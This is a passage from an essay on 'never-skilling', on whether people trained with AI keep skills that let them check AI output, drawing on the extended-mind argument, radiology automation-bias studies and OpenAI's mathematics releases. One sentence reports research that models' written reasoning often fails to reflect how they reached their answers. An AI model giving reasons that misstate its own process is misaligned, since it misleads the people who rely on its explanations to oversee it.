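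The main objection is that AI can also do the judgement and interpretation that earlier machines left to people. When calculators took over long division, teachers could spend more time on choosing a method and making sense of the answer. A chatbot can do those too, so it is less clear what a pupil should practise instead. Yao argues that the calculator comparison works for routine skills but fails for the most advanced ones, partly because AI can't solve truly new problems and partly because people need expertise to catch its errors. The first reason gets weaker as AI improves at unfamiliar problems, but the second applies as long as AI makes some mistakes that matter, even if they are rare.

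Chess is a problem for this objection. For decades, chess programs have judged positions and chosen moves better than any person, yet people still learn to do both well. A machine's ability to do the whole task doesn't prevent people from learning it.

But unassisted practice is easier to preserve in chess than in most work, because people play chess for its own sake and banning machines does no harm. Even so, the ban needs constant enforcement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* reports that in 2020 the website Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating, most often with a chess program. A hospital that switched off its AI might miss more cancers, so it will probably preserve unassisted practice only if someone requires it or pays for it.

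The historical evidence therefore supports the claim that education can adapt more strongly than the claim that it will. The third premise remains largely untested, because none of these studies followed people who had missed a skill and later tried to learn it. Licensing exams could provide that evidence. Yao points out that doctors and lawyers can retake their exams, whereas the programming contests have no retakes. If a licensing body gave an exam without AI and recorded how candidates had trained, the retake results would show how many of those who failed caught up and how long it took.

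## Whether a skill that depends on AI is the person's own

A radiologist who reads scans accurately every day with AI could fail a licensing exam that doesn't allow it. She could reasonably object that she will always have the software at work, just as she will always have a scanner, and that her patients get correct reports. If the exam tests for a job that no longer exists, she may be differently skilled rather than unskilled.

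This is the strongest objection to the term "never-skilling". We can't answer it by citing the definition, because the definition compares people's unassisted scores, and she says those are the wrong scores to use. But she still needs a reason to count what she does with the software as her own ability. The best-known reason comes from a philosophical argument about a man with a notebook.

### Otto's notebook

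In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue that a person's mind can include things outside the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too.

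Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the entry in his notebook guides what he does in the same way as Inga's memory guides her. They don't accept the notebook being outside his head as a reason to treat him differently, since the argument is about whether the mind stops at the head.

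Otto's notebook stores beliefs, but the argument also covers skills such as reading a scan. Players of the computer game Tetris have to work out whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in their heads takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason not to count using the button as thinking too. They also mention trainees in many professions, whose brains develop to work with the tools they learn on, and treat this as an ordinary way to learn, which supports the radiologist's complaint.

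They don't count every tool as part of the mind. The table lists four features that make Otto's a clear case, and how far a chatbot shares them.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Does a chatbot have it? |
|---|---|
| Otto rarely acts without it when it is relevant | For heavy users |
| He can get the information easily | Usually, though the answer can depend on how the user asks |
| He automatically accepts what he finds | For some users, though they often shouldn't |
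| The information is there because he once accepted it | Mostly not |

Clark and Chalmers think the first three features are crucial but are unsure whether the last is necessary. They doubt that the internet would qualify, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting.

Automatic acceptance is the hardest of these to reconcile with good use of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people shouldn't accept a language model's output automatically, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". Raja-Elie Abdulnour, who led the work on supervising trainees, gave an example in WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025). A test suggested that his intensive-care patient had streptococcal pneumonia, but Abdulnour remembered the patient having the same result months earlier and suspected that it was left over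 from the old infection. He asked an AI tool, which confirmed that this was possible. Unlike Otto, who accepts what is in his notebook without checking it, Abdulnour read every word of the answer and looked at its references before advising his team to keep the patient on broad antibiotics.

A radiologist who accepts every mark the software makes on a scan is therefore closer to Otto than one who checks them. Accepting the marks without checking makes the software part of her mind, but it also makes her work less safe. This problem would shrink if the software became so reliable that checking it wasted time, as checking a calculator usually does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* instead calls such tools "AI extenders", a term from Hernández-Orallo and Vold that doesn't require automatic trust. It warns that a person's own ability can weaken while she relies on one.

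### Extension, substitution and extraction

Clark returned to the subject in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025). The three of them built "Digital Andy", a version of ChatGPT's underlying model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They stored 58 of his publications in a database. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question.

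They then asked whether the model itself, rather than its user, had an extended mind, with the database as its notebook, and concluded that it didn't. Digital Andy's answers clearly depend on the database, so in their view, depending on an outside resource isn't enough to make it part of a mind. By the same reasoning, the radiologist's good results with software don't establish that the skill is hers.

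According to *Enacting Media*, Clark has elsewhere stressed that outside tools *complement* what the brain does. Software complements a radiologist if it measures a lump while she judges what the lump is. If the software also makes the judgement, it is closer to a substitute. From the standpoint of extended cognition, Duarte Arias (2025) expects generative AI to substitute for students' thinking more often than it complements it, though he thinks students can use it actively. Loock, in *The Extracted Mind*, goes further and suggests that advanced tools can draw skills out of a person instead of extending her mind.

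Clark has also held that the living person remains "the core and currently the most active element" of an extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes and challenges this, suggesting that a person can instead become part of a system with a machine at its centre. That may fairly describe someone who only approves what the software finds.

Others attribute more of the result to the person. Noller (2025) treats language models as part of extended human agency. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places work with generative AI somewhere between what a person intends herself and what an extended process produces. Both positions are more plausible for someone who directs the AI than for someone who accepts its first answer. The skill may therefore belong to some users of a tool and not to others.

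### Two radiologists with the same score

Suppose Nadia and Clare each read 90 scans in 100 correctly with the same software. Without it, Nadia still reads 90 in 100 correctly, but Clare, who has always accepted its marks, is close to guessing.

A hospital could reasonably treat Clare and Nadia as equals on an ordinary day. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind, which concerns one person's thinking, from distributed cognition, which concerns how people and tools work together. Clare and the software, as a team, do as well as Nadia. But a licensing body has to decide about Clare herself, and three changes to her working day would make that decision harder.

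A short software outage doesn't prove that Clare lacks the skill. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy for the idea that a person's real abilities are only those she always carries with her, but they point out that brains fail too. Inga still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street when she is asleep or drunk, and Otto still believes it in the shower, where he can't read his notebook.

It still matters to her patients. If Clare reads 10,000 scans a year and the software is down for 1% of her working time, about 100 scans will arrive when she can't read them. Some of Inga's colleagues are awake while she sleeps, but an outage affects everyone who depends on the same software. The hospital can send the urgent scans to Nadia if it still employs someone like her.

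**The company changes the model.** Suppose an update makes the software worse at finding small tumours, and Clare's score falls from 90 to 80 although she has done nothing differently. If the software is part of her mind, the company has damaged her skill without her knowledge. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, finds the extended mind plausible and therefore wants policies on who owns and controls the tools people think with.

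An update could also raise Clare's score to 95, and it would be odd to praise her for the improvement. Her case differs from that of a violinist who performs better on a better violin, because the violinist still plays the notes, whereas Clare adds nothing to the software's marks. Nadia would notice either update sooner, because she would start to disagree with the marks more or less often.

Suppose a patient asks why her report lists a shadow on her lung as suspicious. Nadia can point to its ragged edge and to how much it has grown since the last scan. Clare can ask a chatbot for an explanation and pass it on. If the chatbot is part of Clare's mind, she has in a sense given her own reasons.

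However, Richardson and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning often failed to reflect how they had reached their answers. People can be wrong about their own reasons too, so this doesn't completely distinguish Clare from Nadia. The difference is clearer when the patient mentions that she had pneumonia last year. Nadia can look at the scan again with that in mind, while Clare has to ask the chatbot again and hope the new answer is right.

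Individual doctors are also professionally accountable for their decisions, even those shaped by software they can't fully inspect, as *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* points out. Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tool or Teammate?* that accountability, rather than AI's capabilities, should govern how AI enters medical training. By that standard, Clare's score of 90 isn't enough to qualify her.

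Defenders of the extended mind argument can still call the skill Clare's while accepting that it is fragile, partly under a company's control and hard for her to explain.

### Skills that may deserve to lapse

Many people in medicine reach a similar conclusion without a philosophical argument. They think some skills are no longer worth the time it takes to learn them, whether or not a skill that depends on AI is the person's own.

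In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports for Newsweek that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, once worried about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," he recalled thinking, and he wondered how they would deal with complications. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology has advanced enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without open surgery. He expects people to find similar solutions for AI, but said they would have to work towards them.

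His story is a good reason not to assume that every lost skill will be missed. But he said "many" complications, not all. The technology also took years to catch up, and meanwhile patients needed someone who could do the older operation. A surgeon can usually see that she has a problem because the patient is bleeding in front of her, whereas if the software misses a tumour and Clare accepts the result, she sees no sign of the error on her screen.

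Training time is limited, which is another reason to let some skills go. According to *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει την Ιατρική*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter wrote in *JAMA* in October 2026 that they want medical schools to strengthen the skills that matter more with AI, add new ones and carefully cut requirements that matter less. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και Ιατρική Εκπαίδευση* (To Pontiki, 2026) adds that students would memorise fewer facts, but would still learn how the body works, how disease changes it and how drugs act, and would know by heart whatever they need in an emergency.

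Wachter returned to the subject on 7 November at the annual meeting of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), where he spoke with Marc Triola, who oversees medical education at NYU Grossman School of Medicine, and Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health. According to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026), they urged schools to quickly change what and how they teach, and to focus on doctors' unique human skills. The AAMC had listed never-skilling and the value of "friction" in learning among the session's topics. Schools that focus on uniquely human skills still face a difficult choice about skills like reading scans, which software can also do but which doctors may need in order to judge the software.

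The American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society take a similar position in a framework on doctors' responsibilities. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, they expect doctors to keep exercising clinical judgement and to help decide which work needs a human, but they don't aim to preserve every task that doctors do today.

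TechTarget also describes a more radical *JAMA* article, which predicts that AI alone will probably do the thinking parts of medicine better than doctors, or than doctors and AI together. If this is right about reading scans, a hospital gains little from Clare's or Nadia's skill in routine work and doesn't need to preserve it for that purpose. Two of the article's authors are the chief executive of the health company Curai and the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, so they may have a commercial interest in the prediction. The hospital would also need a way to confirm that the software was better, and to notice if a later version was worse.

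Most of those who want to drop old skills therefore still want people to learn judgement. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* compares AI to the calculator and expects doctors to move on to higher-level work, including validating AI. But it also says that this work requires deep medical knowledge, and that never-skilling is a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. Burk-Rafel and Wachter also want students to learn "supervisory reasoning", or judging an AI's proposals independently and deciding when to accept or change them. *To Pontiki* reports that they want trainees to practise with and without AI, on simulated cases that contain errors, and exams to separate the trainee's contribution from the AI's.

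People still disagree about how much reasoning doctors will need. In Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Clinical reasoning isn’t going away’*, Charles Binkley of Hackensack Meridian Health says that AI will make clinical reasoning more important. He wants students to write their first clinical note themselves, because writing it develops that reasoning. Miriam Hoffman, a dean at the affiliated medical school, says that nobody knows which cognitive skills doctors will need in fifteen years. Her uncertainty is a reason to be more cautious about dropping judgement from training than about dropping facts, since a doctor can look up a fact in seconds but can't acquire judgement that way.

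### The process as part of the competence

Richardson and colleagues would deny that Nadia and Clare have the same competence, even when the software works perfectly. They call two systems "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs and "strongly equivalent" if they also do so by the same process. They hold that intelligence consists of the process, which includes making attempts, meeting resistance, tolerating uncertainty and revising. Nadia and Clare have equal scores, but only Nadia goes through that process when she reads a scan.

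They propose "process audits" to measure the difference. An examiner could give each woman new information halfway through a case and see whether she revises her view, or challenge her answer and see whether she addresses the objection or gives in. Someone who reached a worse answer through a fuller process could get a higher score. This scoring makes sense for a trainee, whose process may predict how well she will do later, but a patient would rather have the right answer.

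One of their own examples also gives Clare a possible reply. They say a swarm of honeybees carries out the process when it chooses a nest site, although the work is spread across many scouts. If a swarm can count as one solver, perhaps Clare and her software can too. The process would then have to take place somewhere in the pair, but not necessarily in Clare.

But Richardson and colleagues also require that the work change how the solver approaches the next problem. Nadia may learn from a tumour she nearly missed, while Clare learns little from accepting the software's mark. The software usually stays the same until its maker releases another version, so together Clare and the software could produce good readings for years without either improving.

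### Owning a skill and being independent of the tool

Reasonable people can disagree about whether the skill is Clare's own, because the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of her mind. Her ability to check the software depends instead on whether she makes different mistakes from it. Suppose the software alone also reads 90 scans in 100 correctly.

| Out of 100 scans | Nadia | Clare |
|---|---|---|
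| Reader and software both right | 85 | 90 |
| Reader right, software wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Reader wrong, software right | 5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 10 |

Each woman is right 90 times, but Nadia disagrees with the software on ten scans, and the software is wrong on five of them. If the hospital settles every disagreement correctly, for example with further tests, it gets 95 correct readings. Clare never disagrees with the software, so the hospital has no disagreements to check and stays at 90. Her agreement also gives the hospital no extra reason to trust the software.

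The extended mind argument makes this problem plainer. Clark and Chalmers say that when Otto looks in his notebook, he is doing something closer to introspection than to looking at the outside world. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. However often he rereads the entry, he will still walk to the wrong street. He needs a map, or Inga, to find the mistake. So if the software is part of Clare's mind, she and the software together may have the skill of reading scans, but they can't independently check the software.

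Being able to read scans alone isn't enough for independence either. A third radiologist, Ines, might learn from the software's marks so thoroughly that she scores 90 without it, but misreads the same ten scans that it does. She could work through an outage and explain her decisions, and nobody would doubt that the skill was hers, but she would be no better than Clare at checking the software.

The way Nadia works could also make her less independent. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* hypothesizes that a doctor who first reads an AI's complete account of a case will judge the case within the AI's framing, and so think of fewer alternatives and miss more of the AI's errors. If this is right, Nadia should write down her own reading before she sees the software's.

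A check doesn't always need a person with the skill. A biopsy can reveal a mistake that Clare and the software share, and so can a program trained on different data, if it doesn't make the same mistake. The hospital can therefore decide whether Clare should approve the next version of the software without first deciding whether her skill is her own. It can give her a set of scans that the current version misreads, leave the software on, and count how many of its mistakes she catches.

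## Whether people can check work they could not do

Clare can't check the software she uses, because she can't judge a scan without the software's marks. But people often check work that they couldn't have done. Someone who can't solve a hard Sudoku can still tell whether a finished one is right. The fourth premise of the argument about future evaluators, that checking AI well requires the skill, is therefore true of only some work.

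### When judging is easier than producing

Solving a Sudoku can take an hour of false starts. To check a finished grid, you confirm that the original clues are still there and that each row, column and box contains the numbers 1 to 9. A grid that meets these conditions is correct by definition, so the checker doesn't need to know how anyone solved it.

A diagnosis has no such list of checks. Suppose an AI attributes a man's chest pain to a strained muscle because the pain gets worse when he presses on his ribs. Every sentence in its answer may be true, but the reviewer still has to think of a blood clot in the lung, which the answer doesn't mention, and ask whether the man has been on a long flight. To notice what is missing, she has to do most of what she would do to diagnose him herself.

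People without legal skill can check part of a legal argument. Anyone with access to a database can confirm that the court decisions it cites exist, but it takes a lawyer to suspect that another decision has overruled one of them.

Software faults can be just as hard to see. Suppose a program checks that an account holds enough money and then subtracts the withdrawal. If the account holds £100 and two people withdraw £80 at the same moment, both checks can pass before either subtraction happens, and the bank pays out £160. Each line of the program looks right, and it passes any test that makes one withdrawal at a time. A reviewer who has never dealt with this kind of fault has little reason to look for it. The programmers who learned Trio with AI were also weakest at finding errors.

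In all of these cases, checking is easy if someone can list beforehand everything a correct answer must satisfy. Confirming an error is also easier than finding one. A first-year student can understand why the flight matters once a doctor has mentioned it. Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*, say that staff verify AI output partly by comparing it with outside sources and partly with their own knowledge. A person without the skill can make some of those comparisons but doesn't have much knowledge of their own to check against.

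### OpenAI's mathematics release

Mathematics now has both kinds of checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased AI model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

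For the others, people have to read the argument. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, according to a summary in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. A wrong sign is easy to confirm once someone points to the line, but finding it means following the argument that far. Accounts differ on who found it. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

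Checking a research proof by reading it takes nearly as much skill as writing one. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems that leading experts in each field had set for a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several AI solutions that had at first looked credible.

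Even experts may be unable to check work when there is too much of it or it is badly written. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

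### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

When a computer accepts a Lean proof, somebody still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. If its Lean definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number, the proof is trivial (8 = 1 + 7, 10 = 1 + 9) and the computer will accept it. A mathematician can catch this by reading the definition, without following the rest of the proof. Lean can therefore reduce the part that still needs an expert from hundreds of pages to a few definitions.

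Somebody also has to check that the Lean proof matches the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement with a false proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. The false proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the Lean proof did not confirm the original argument.

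Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, its September 2026 solution to a prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper bounds one function using four more derivatives of another function than the bound covers, while the closest Lean version uses five. The Lean result is therefore weaker at that step, and it rests on a different calculation. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. People can therefore have good reason to believe the theorem without knowing whether the paper's explanation of it is sound.

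Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because ordinary mathematical writing can be ambiguous. A mathematician can still compare a single paper with its Lean translation, but she needs to understand both.

### Knowing a field through conversation

Some people learn to discuss a practice as its practitioners do, and to make sensible judgements about it, without being able to perform it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this *interactional expertise*. In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, they contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

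Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, though he did none of the physics himself. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions in writing. Nine researchers in the field then tried to tell which set of answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins.

This is encouraging for future evaluators, since it suggests that a person could learn to question a radiologist's reasoning without becoming a radiologist. But another of their experiments shows a limit. Collins, Evans and colleagues asked colour-blind people to answer questions as if they could see colours normally, and judges mostly failed to pick them out. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, but they still can't tell a red wire from a green one by looking. Similarly, a reviewer might discuss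 lung tumours fluently but miss one on a scan. Interactional expertise should help most when the evidence is in words, such as the argument for a treatment plan.

Collins and Evans argue that people acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in conversation with practitioners. A trainee who talks mainly with an AI would have some advantages, because the AI has learned from a vast amount of practitioners' writing and will answer basic questions at any hour. It may teach facts and vocabulary better than a busy consultant would.

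An AI is a poor source of standards for judging its own work, though. The physicists who talked to Collins had built the detectors, disagreed with one another and could tell him when he was wrong. An AI that regularly takes a harmless scar for a tumour can't correct a trainee who makes the same mistake, and it may teach her to explain, in correct medical language, why scars like that are suspicious. She would sound like an expert to the AI and to anyone else who had learned from it.

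A hospital could repeat Collins's test by having judges who learned to read scans without AI question both her and a practising radiologist. Passing would show that she could talk like a radiologist, but not that she could catch errors. To test that, the hospital would have to ask her to check work that contains errors.

### Novices and experts given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

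| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they were still wrong more than half the time. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little effect of experience.

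These figures compare readings made after correct suggestions with readings made after wrong ones. They don't compare either with unaided readings, so some of the inexperienced readers might have misjudged the same mammograms without advice. A system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would also be unusually bad. If errors are rarer in practice, reviewers may be less alert to them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* deals with the first of these problems, because its nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how many times each group rated those scans as normal, out of 30 readings.

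| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the inexperienced readers cleared as many of these scans as the very experienced ones did, but with AI they deferred to the software. This counts against the claim that reviewers need only the unassisted skill, since the inexperienced readers had that skill on this measure. Perhaps they could reach the right answer but didn't trust it enough to contradict the software, or perhaps the experienced readers had seen many more harmless vessels that look like aneurysms. With so few readers, the pattern could also partly reflect the particular people in each group.

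In both studies, experience helped people resist wrong advice, but the results differ on whether experience is enough. In the eardrum study, wrong advice didn't mislead the most experienced doctors, which is closer to the aneurysm result. None of these studies can separate skill from the other things that come with a long career, such as seniority and the confidence to disagree.

They also tested short suggestions and marks on images, whereas a chatbot can generate arguments for its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language may make automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading AI explanations lowered medical students' accuracy. Greengrass treats an AI's explanation as one more output to check. A reviewer who doesn't know enough to judge a diagnosis often won't know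 enough to judge the reasons for it either.

### What a reviewer's skill is worth

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports for a hospital and 50 of them are wrong. A skilled reviewer who catches 80% of the errors misses 10, while a reviewer who catches 30% misses 35. Both sign off the same number of reports, so the hospital won't see the difference unless it learns which reports were wrong.

Reviewers can also add errors to correct reports. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. If each reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct reports, she adds 19 errors. The skilled reviewer then leaves 29 errors, still well below the original 50. The other leaves 54, which is worse than having no reviewer.

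Hospitals may hope to make up for weak reviewers by adding a second AI. Suppose the second AI reads the same scans and the hospital corrects every error where the two systems disagree. The human reviewer then catches her usual share of the remaining errors. The table ignores false alarms.

| Second AI | Errors it exposes | Left by a reviewer who catches 30% | Left by a reviewer who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
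| None | 0 of 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Repeats 10 of the 50 mistakes | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| Repeats 40 of the 50 mistakes | 10 | 28 | 8 |
| Repeats all 50 mistakes | 0 | 35 | 10 |

With a second AI that makes different mistakes from the first, the weak reviewer misses fewer errors than the skilled reviewer working alone. A second AI that makes the same mistakes doesn't help her and may do harm. The two systems agree on all 1,000 reports, and a reviewer who takes this as confirmation could check less carefully. If she then caught only 10% of the errors, 45 would remain.

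An answer can be wrong even when the second AI or Clare agrees with it, so the hospital still needs to settle some cases another way, such as with a biopsy or a reader who hasn't seen either AI's output.

A second AI is more useful when it gives people something they can check. Bastounis and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra whether a step in the Navier–Stokes paper matched the Lean code. It replied that the paper requires four extra derivatives and the Lean theorem requires five, and gave the page and line numbers, so a mathematician could look up both passages and confirm the mismatch. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the October results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". That verdict alone doesn't show whether the result is correct, since the older model could have failed to follow a correct proof.

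People can also learn an AI's errors. Monteith and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. Showing mis-skilling requires this kind of later test. Like Ines, a reviewer who has learned the AI's errors adds no more than the second AI in the last row of the table.

### AI that is better than the experts

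All of this assumes that a skilled person can improve on the AI. Greengrass cites work by Brodeur and colleagues in which a language model outperformed doctors on several tests of diagnosis and treatment decisions. If AI makes fewer mistakes than any doctor, the profession could keep all its old skills and still have nobody able to supervise the AI.

The arithmetic supports this worry. Suppose the AI improves until only 5 reports in 1,000 are wrong, and the skilled reviewer is as good as before. She corrects 4 of the 5 errors but wrongly changes about 20 correct reports, so her review raises the number of errors from 5 to about 21. Her review reduces errors only if

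catch rate × AI error rate > wrong-change rate × (1 − AI error rate)

If a checker catches 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 2% of the reports it got right, she helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about 2.4% of reports. Below that rate, a hospital shouldn't let her overrule the AI on her own judgement.

A radiologist who is less accurate than an AI can still help a hospital find the AI's mistakes. Suppose she reads 1,000 scans without seeing the AI's answers, which are simply "tumour" or "no tumour". She is right on 90% of them and the AI on 99%, and neither is more likely to be wrong on the scans the other gets wrong. They would disagree on about 108 scans, which would include about nine of the AI's ten errors.

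| Out of 1,000 scans | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 891 | 9 |
| Radiologist wrong | 99 | 1 |

The radiologist and the AI disagree on 108 scans, and the AI is right on 99 of those, so the hospital would be making a serious mistake if it always sided with the radiologist. If it sent the 108 scans for a further test, it would find 9 of the AI's 10 errors, whereas testing 108 scans at random would find about one. Although the radiologist is much less accurate than the AI, comparing their readings makes the search for the AI's errors roughly eight times as efficient, provided that she reads the scans independently.

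Whether that justifies 1,000 extra readings depends on how much harm the missed errors do. A hospital might ask for independent readings of only a sample, which would be enough to notice if a new version of the software was worse.

A skilled person may also have information that the AI lacks. BMJ's article on the first thought warns that an AI's reasoning depends on the information someone chose to enter. If nobody recorded the man's long flight, a better model won't necessarily prompt anyone for it. A doctor who can form her own diagnosis has a reason to ask about it, and can do so before she consults the AI.

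Safeguards other than skill can also limit the harm from AI errors. Greengrass describes three properties, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, that make an AI's errors easier to manage: people can recognise the error, they can correct it without too much effort, and a wrong suggestion can't trigger a serious action by itself. The third property is useful when people don't recognise the error. If a surgeon never operates without a biopsy, a patient with a false "tumour" result goes through an unnecessary biopsy and some worry but doesn't lose a lung. This doesn't help much with a false "no tumour" result, since nobody orders a biopsy for a scan that looks clear.

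Checking is hardest when no later test, such as a biopsy, will show whether the work was right. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory at the foundation of particle physics is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists, who "would like to be convinced that it is correct", decides what to do. The physicists can make progress without being able to write such a proof themselves. They can ask for a Lean version, check that its definitions describe the theory physicists use, and pick out the steps where earlier attempts went wrong. Each of these takes years of training in the subject, which the committee members got before an AI could do the work for them.

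## Whether future evaluators will have an unassisted baseline

People who trained without AI, like those five physicists, will become rare. The fifth premise of the argument about future evaluators is that nothing else will preserve an unassisted baseline, either for each person or for a whole profession.

### How many learners use AI

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. Of these, 95% used AI, up from 66% in the 2024 survey, and 94% had used it for assessed work.

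The poll shows that few students avoid AI, but it doesn't show how much of their work AI did or that most have stopped practising. The 95% includes students who used it only for translation or video captions. For assessed work, students most often asked it to explain concepts (61%), which can help them learn. Only 12% had put AI-generated text straight into their work, though that was up from 3% two years earlier.

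The figures for medical trainees, 85.5% using AI and 97.1% with no formal instruction in it, should also be read with care. Tsim and colleagues took both from *Familiar but unprepared*, a survey by Benton and colleagues published in *Surgery* in 2026. The 85.5% combines clinical decisions, academic writing and research, so a resident who has a chatbot polish her article counts the same as one who asks it for diagnoses. The 97.1% refers to instruction in AI and doesn't measure how well the trainees were learning medicine.

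Other surveys also find that AI use is more common than AI training, though the gap varies. In *Preparing tomorrow’s physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, 9 of 154 medical students, interns and residents had no experience with AI, while 70.1% had no training in it. In *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, a French survey of health professionals and students, 6.6% had received formal training.

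*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports that German trainees in general practice had learned to use AI by trial and error and worried that easy access to it might cover for gaps in supervision. An experiment that Stephenson and Armstrong describe gives some support to that worry. Medical students diagnosed virtual patients with or without AI, and with or without feedback. Those with AI and no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident, while those with AI and feedback from both the tool and their lecturers scored highest.

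Supervisors are using AI more too. In 2026, 81% of American physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*.

A university can still test new students without AI, but more of them now arrive having learned with it. In the British poll, 51% said they had used generative AI at school, up from 44% a year earlier.

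### Whether junior jobs still provide practice

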